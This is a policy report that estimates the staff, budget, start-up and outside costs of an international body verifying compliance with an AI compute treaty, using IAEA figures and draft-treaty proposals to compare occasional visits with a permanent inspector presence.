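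He doesn't estimate the number of auditors, but sampling could keep it low. Suppose a company says that 10% of its computing power goes to AI research, and auditors want to know the true share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. A random sample of about 860 chip-hours would be enough, however large the company is. If auditors took two hours to review each chip-hour and repeated the audit every quarter, they would need about four people per company, or 166 for 40 companies. If software cut each review to 15 minutes, 21 people could audit all 40 companies.

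That is far fewer than the 1,750 reviewers estimated earlier for checking individual jobs, but an allocation audit also verifies much less. At a company with 1 million H100-equivalents, an error of two percentage points equals 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours, or one of 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 months. An allocation audit would therefore suit a limit on the share of computing power spent on research, but it couldn't enforce the draft treaty's limit on training runs.

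Software could probably do most of the reading, since companies' logs are already electronic. Deciding what a computing job was for is harder. Lifland points out that a company could do AI research with its own public model and count the work as serving customers, or do the research with a competitor's model. Auditors might then have to find out who the customers were, which raises privacy problems. Baker and colleagues think measurements of power use may distinguish training from ordinary use, but not one kind of ordinary use from another.

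In 2025, the IAEA reported that software for reviewing surveillance images had substantially reduced inspectors' work. It had approved the software for use at seven facilities in Canada. But it didn't say how many hours the software saved, so its experience doesn't show how much time software would save analysts verifying an AI treaty. These analysts would face an added problem, because a company could write code that misleads the reviewing software. People would have to test the software against such code and investigate the cases it couldn't classify.

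### Adding up the analysts

The table combines these workloads and adds the teams that write the regular judgments on each country. These teams have 20 analysts each for the United States and China, two for each of the other 30 countries with suitable data centers, and 20 for the rest of the world.

| Work | Assumed workload | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking registers | 460 sites, four updates a year, one day each | 9 |
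| Explaining mismatches | One in 1,000 chips a year, two hours each | 43 |
| Judging countries | Country teams described above | 120 |
| Searching for undeclared sites | 5,000 flagged places and 100 tips a year | 41 |
| Auditing computing use | 40 companies, 860 samples each per quarter | 21–166 |
| Total | | 234–379 |

The country teams are the largest fixed item, and the estimate of their size has the least evidence behind it. Doubling them would add 120 people, more than the 103 added by refusing tips and searching 20,000 places. If the treaty required reviewers to check individual jobs, the 220 to 1,750 people estimated earlier would replace the auditors in the table. These figures exclude managers, programmers and the inspectors who follow up on suspicions.

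### How many suspicious sites would inspectors visit?

The filters above produce 25 challenge inspections a year. If each takes six inspectors five days, the total is 750 inspector-days a year. That would require 14 to 18 inspectors at the IAEA's rate of 42 to 54 field days per inspector a year.

The body would need more people than that to keep a team ready to leave at any time, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state to grant access within 24 hours. If each inspector is on call one week in four, keeping a team of six ready takes 24 inspectors. They could carry out roughly 34 to 43 inspections a year, about enough if the United States and China each received the draft's maximum of 20. Keeping two teams ready, in case suspicions arose in both countries at once, would take 48 people.

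The closest real figures are for the IAEA's short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors made 140 of these visits in 2017 and 183 in 2018, or 5% to 6% of all their visits, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. If an AI body made 183 challenge inspections a year, it would need 100 to 130 inspectors for those alone.

But the IAEA's figures aren't a count of suspected secret sites. Baker explains that inspectors also use these visits to check places that states have already reported, such as uranium mines. The older power to demand a "special inspection" is closer to a challenge inspection, but the IAEA rarely uses it. It didn't demand one in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a possible reactor. The nuclear record therefore supports almost any number between zero and 183, and there is no record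 for AI, so the estimate of 25 is only a planning assumption.

A visit may not settle the matter either. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. The head of the IAEA later reported that Iran had tried to clean up the locations and repeatedly failed to give credible explanations. Analysts can spend far longer on such a case than inspectors spend at the site.

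Chips don't leave particles behind. If a government removed them during the 24 hours before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might find only an empty hall with a large power supply and cooling system. Analysts would then need satellite images of trucks leaving, or a witness who knew where the chips went.

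## What would the whole body cost under different assumptions?

Nobody appears to have published an itemized budget for a complete AI verification body. Adding up the tasks and prices from the earlier sections gives roughly $110 million to $570 million a year if inspectors visit data centers one to four times a year, and $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion if they stay there around the clock.

Most published proposals give no amount. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues specifies who would adopt the budget and who would pay for it, but its article on governance gives no amount. Curl mentions proposals for an AI organization that would cost more than $100 billion in total, but he doesn't break that figure down. The closest plan with a cost estimate is for CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, which does no inspections. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84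 million a year to do its assigned work, compared with an operating budget of $15 million.

### Three cases

The three cases below are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. In the first, a team of four inspectors visits each site once a year for three days. In the second, a team of the same size makes four such visits a year. In the third, two inspectors are on duty at every site around the clock. For a hypothetical 300 sites, these arrangements would take 36, 144 and 3,150 inspectors, respectively.

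The best current replacement for the 300 is about 360, the extrapolated number of sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Only 42 of these are on Epoch AI's list of known operating sites. The 10,000 threshold has a practical basis: *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing a 2026 paper on eight verification proposals, estimates that enforcement breaks down at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, even if nobody is actively hiding chips.

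The other lines rest on these assumptions:

- **Field days.** The low values assume that an inspector spends 100 days a year at sites. The high values use 42, the lower figure for the IAEA.
- **Large campuses.** For the permanent presence, the high value gives each of the 60 largest sites ten posts instead of two.
- **Chip plants and stores.** There are 30 plants and 100 stores, both guesses. Inspectors visit them as often as data centers in the low values for the first two cases. The high values put two posts at each plant. With a permanent presence, plants have two to ten posts and stores get quarterly visits.
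- **Analysts.** The high value doubles the country teams and has the body search 20,000 places itself, without tips from intelligence agencies.
- **Technical staff.** The IAEA has about 285 to 435 safeguards staff who are neither inspectors nor analysts, for 1,388 locations. The low value shrinks the smaller number in proportion to the 360 sites, and the high value keeps the larger one whole.
- **Administration.** This adds 28% to the staff, the same proportion as the IAEA's central administration adds to its verification budget.
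- **Equipment.** Cameras, seals and meters cost $100,000 to $770,000 per site over five years. The first figure is a guess, and the second is the price at which sending inspectors more often would be cheaper.

Code reviewers cost $547,000 each, and everyone else costs the IAEA's average of $184,000, which already includes offices and ordinary travel.

| Line | One visit a year, low–high | Four visits a year, low–high | Permanent presence, low–high |
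|---|---|---|---|
| Data center inspectors | 43–103 | 173–411 | 3,780–6,300 |
| Inspectors for chip plants and stores | 16–344 | 62–429 | 363–1,689 |
| Challenge inspection teams | 24–48 | 24–48 | 24–48 |
| Analysts | 213–436 | 213–436 | 213–436 |
| Auditors and code reviewers | 21–166 | 21–166 | 220–1,750 |
| Technical staff | 75–435 | 75–435 | 75–435 |
| Administration | 110–429 | 159–539 | 1,309–2,984 |
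| **All staff** | **502–1,961** | **727–2,464** | **5,984–13,642** |
| Cost of staff except reviewers | $89m–$330m | $130m–$423m | $1,061m–$2,188m |
| Cost of auditors and reviewers | $11m–$91m | $11m–$91m | $120m–$957m |
| Equipment per year | $7m–$55m | $7m–$55m | $7m–$55m |
| **Total per year (rounded)** | **$110m–$480m** | **$150m–$570m** | **$1,190m–$3,200m** |

With quarterly visits, data center inspectors make up only a sixth to a quarter of the staff, so four times as many visits raise the total by just 20% to 40%. In the high column, chip plants and stores need more inspectors than data centers do, although hardly any proposals specify how many people should watch the plants and stores.

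The low total for quarterly visits is probably too low. Visits to data centers, plants and stores would take about 23,500 inspector-days a year, which would cost $300 million to $470 million at the IAEA's average cost per inspector-day. The low total is smaller mostly because it is based on inspectors spending twice as many days in the field as the IAEA's do. The total for annual visits also looks low. It is only about $25 million more than IFP wants for one country's testing office, but it would have to fund an international inspectorate.

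Curl's top-down estimate for a body that enforces standards is $50 million to $500 million. The cost of annual visits falls within that range, and the cost of quarterly visits exceeds it only at the high end. A permanent presence would cost two to six times the top of the range. The overlap in the first two cases is weaker evidence for these estimates than it seems, because Curl's range is based partly on the IAEA, and most of the unit costs in the table also come from the IAEA.

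The cheaper cases also provide less assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Even the smallest of the 360 sites could break the draft treaty's limit in just over a day, so four visits a year would show little except whether the chips were still there. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, quarterly visits with meters and a rough log of jobs might be enough. The same paper describes a top level of assurance that combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception. It rates that level as not yet feasible, so the $3.2 billion wouldn't buy it either.

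None of the cases includes the staff to enforce a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how inspectors could verify a ban, but the number of inspectors depends on which research states would prohibit, which the paper leaves open. Scher and colleagues guess that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft would restrict. If the body interviewed 10,000 of them once a year and each interview took two working days of staff time, it would need about 96 more people, or $23 million a year including administration. Auditors stationed inside companies would be extra.

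### Which assumptions move the total most?

The next table starts from the low total for quarterly visits, $150 million, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Rank | Assumption | Change | New total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent presence | Two posts at all 360 sites instead of visits | $1.0bn |
| 2 | Declaration threshold | 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000 | $490m |
| 3 | Monitoring hardware | Working devices at all sites instead of none | $250m |
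| 4 | Pay | $500,000 for every inspector | $240m |
| 5 | Visit frequency | Monthly visits to data centers instead of quarterly | $230m |

The last three are too close to rank reliably. The gap between them and the first two is much larger than any plausible error in the arithmetic.

Inspectors could be permanently based at a data center without staffing it around the clock. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear plant. If two residents worked ordinary hours at each of the 360 data centers, the body would need 720 of them and would cost about $280 million in total instead of $1.0 billion. They would get to know the building and the staff, and could turn up unannounced at night. But the operator would know when they were normally off duty, so cameras and seals would have to cover those hours. Keeping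 two posts only at the 60 largest sites and visiting the rest would cost about $290 million.

The threshold would affect the cost most if the body inspected every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in the same way. Quarterly three-day visits by teams of four to 54,000 sites would cost $9.9 billion a year, but a site with three servers wouldn't need that much inspection. If sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents got one inspector for one day a year, and no equipment, the total would fall to about $630 million a year. If states moved the small clusters into shared facilities, leaving about 460 sites, it would be under $170 million, though someone would have to pay for the facilities.

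In the other direction, raising the threshold to 100,000 would leave 60 sites and cut the total to $90 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar approach, built mainly on a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and voluntary reports from operators. Inspectors would routinely visit only top-tier facilities and would otherwise follow up anomalies or requests from member states. Such a body would spend most of its money on analysts and data, and half of the world's computing power would be at sites that inspectors visited only when something looked wrong.

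Monitoring hardware raises the total in the table because it replaces cheaper quarterly visits. Installing and maintaining network taps and sensors at all 360 sites would cost the body about $140 million a year, while the visits cost about $40 million. If only half of the sites had the hardware, the total would be $200 million. If the body had a permanent presence at the sites, the hardware would save money instead. Devices that halved the number of posts and left work for only 200 reviewers would save the body between $320 million and $1.5 billion a year. A planner shouldn't count on these savings at first. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, and operators could begin fitting it to existing chips only after that.

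Pay could raise the total substantially if the body loses control of it. The $240 million in the table is the total if all 259 inspectors earn the bottom of the pay range for frontier engineers. If they each earned $3 million, the total would be $890 million. If only the 21 auditors earned that much, the total would be about $200 million.

Visit frequency affects the total cost least, although governments have historically argued most over the number of inspections. Visiting data centers, chip plants and stores annually instead of quarterly would save about $40 million a year. A state that wants fewer visits probably wants secrecy, and cost is a poor argument for or against reducing them.

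### Costs before the first inspection

The yearly totals leave out most of what it takes to open the doors. For quarterly visits, four items can be estimated:

- Six months of staff costs before inspections start, at the upper end of what GAO found governments need for recruiting inspectors: $70 million to $260 million.
- Cameras, seals and meters for 360 sites: $36 million to $280 million. The yearly totals already include this, spread over five years.
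- A cash reserve of a third of a year's budget: $50 million to $190 million.
- A first count of the chips. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a day, a complete count of the 26.6 million H100-equivalents at these sites would take 26,600 inspector-days and cost about $110 million. Spot checks would cost far less, but they assume that the register is honest.

Without the full count, the body would need $160 million to $720 million to start, about as much as it would then spend each year. The same calculation gives $120 million to $650 million for annual visits and $1.0 billion to $2.9 billion for a permanent presence. A headquarters and secure computer systems would cost extra.

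A large reserve makes sense because members of international organizations pay late. An EU statement on the IAEA's 2025 accounts reports that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of that year's regular assessment, and warns of a serious liquidity risk. An AI body could be more exposed because, under the draft treaty, only members of the Executive Council pay into the regular budget, and at first those are the United States and China. They must also agree on the budget, so either could block it. If they split the cost equally and one stopped paying, a reserve of a third of a year's budget would cover the shortfall for eight months.

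Developing monitoring hardware could cost far more than the other start-up work. The earlier estimate was $550 million for 500 engineers over two years, and the draft treaty has the verification body lead this research. If the body also had to fund it, the engineers would cost more each year than the whole low-end budget for quarterly visits. Baker and colleagues say that pilot programs and attempts to defeat the equipment also have to come first, and they suggest that government AI safety institutes, defense research agencies and philanthropists could fund research. Governments could start paying for this before they agree on a treaty.

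### Costs outside the body's budget

The body's members and the companies it inspects would have their own expenses, some larger than the body's budget. The table gives the yearly costs that can be estimated.

| Who pays | For what | Four visits a year | Permanent presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification body | Everything in the three cases | $150m–$570m | $1.2bn–$3.2bn |
| States | Escorts for data center inspectors | $25m–$31m | $1.2bn–$2.3bn |
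| Operators | Computing time lost to spot checks | $14m–$350m | $14m–$350m |
| States, if they choose monitoring hardware | Research and a trusted data center | $350m | $350m |
| Operators, if states choose monitoring hardware | Buying and replacing devices | $2.1bn | $2.1bn |

The escort figures assume nearly two escorts per inspector, as at the missile factory in Utah. A country that trusted international staff more than the Americans trusted the Soviets might need fewer. The table leaves out the cost of extra surveillance of AI projects by intelligence agencies, which could be large, because nobody outside those agencies could say what it would be.

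The cost of lost time to operators depends on the training limit. The lower value is for a violation that takes 10,000 chips for a year, with each check stopping 100 chips for a day. The higher value is for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with each check stopping a single eight-chip server. If each of those checks stopped 100 chips instead, operators would lose about $4.4 billion a year, more than the cost of the most expensive inspectorate in the first table. Companies would then care more about how inspectors examine a chip than about how much their governments pay for the body.

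Consolidating small clusters would require a one-time cost of around $50 billion for new facilities. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, but would have to compensate the owners. Buying all the chips in clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $140 billion worldwide at 2025 prices. The draft avoids most of this purchase cost because owners keep their chips, though they might still claim compensation for moving costs and interruptions.

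Governments could recover the body's budget from the industry. Curl suggests matching each member's dues to what the organization does, as the International Maritime Organization does when it charges countries by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. The AI equivalent would be a charge per chip. Across 36 million H100-equivalents, the annual charge would be $4 to $16 each for quarterly visits and $33 to $89 each for a permanent presence. The IAPS proposal for private export audits, which are a narrower job, would cost $2.50 per chip. Today's AI chips cost their owners about $220 billion a year if the purchase price is spread over five years, so even a $3.2 billion budget would add about 1.5% to spending on chips, not counting buildings and power.

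A charge per declared chip gives states a reason to declare fewer, but $16 a year is trivial compared with a chip's price of about $31,000. A government that hides chips will have stronger motives than avoiding the charge. If the body also charged operators for monitoring devices, the cost per chip would be several times higher, and small owners might start to find it worthwhile to leave a few servers undeclared.
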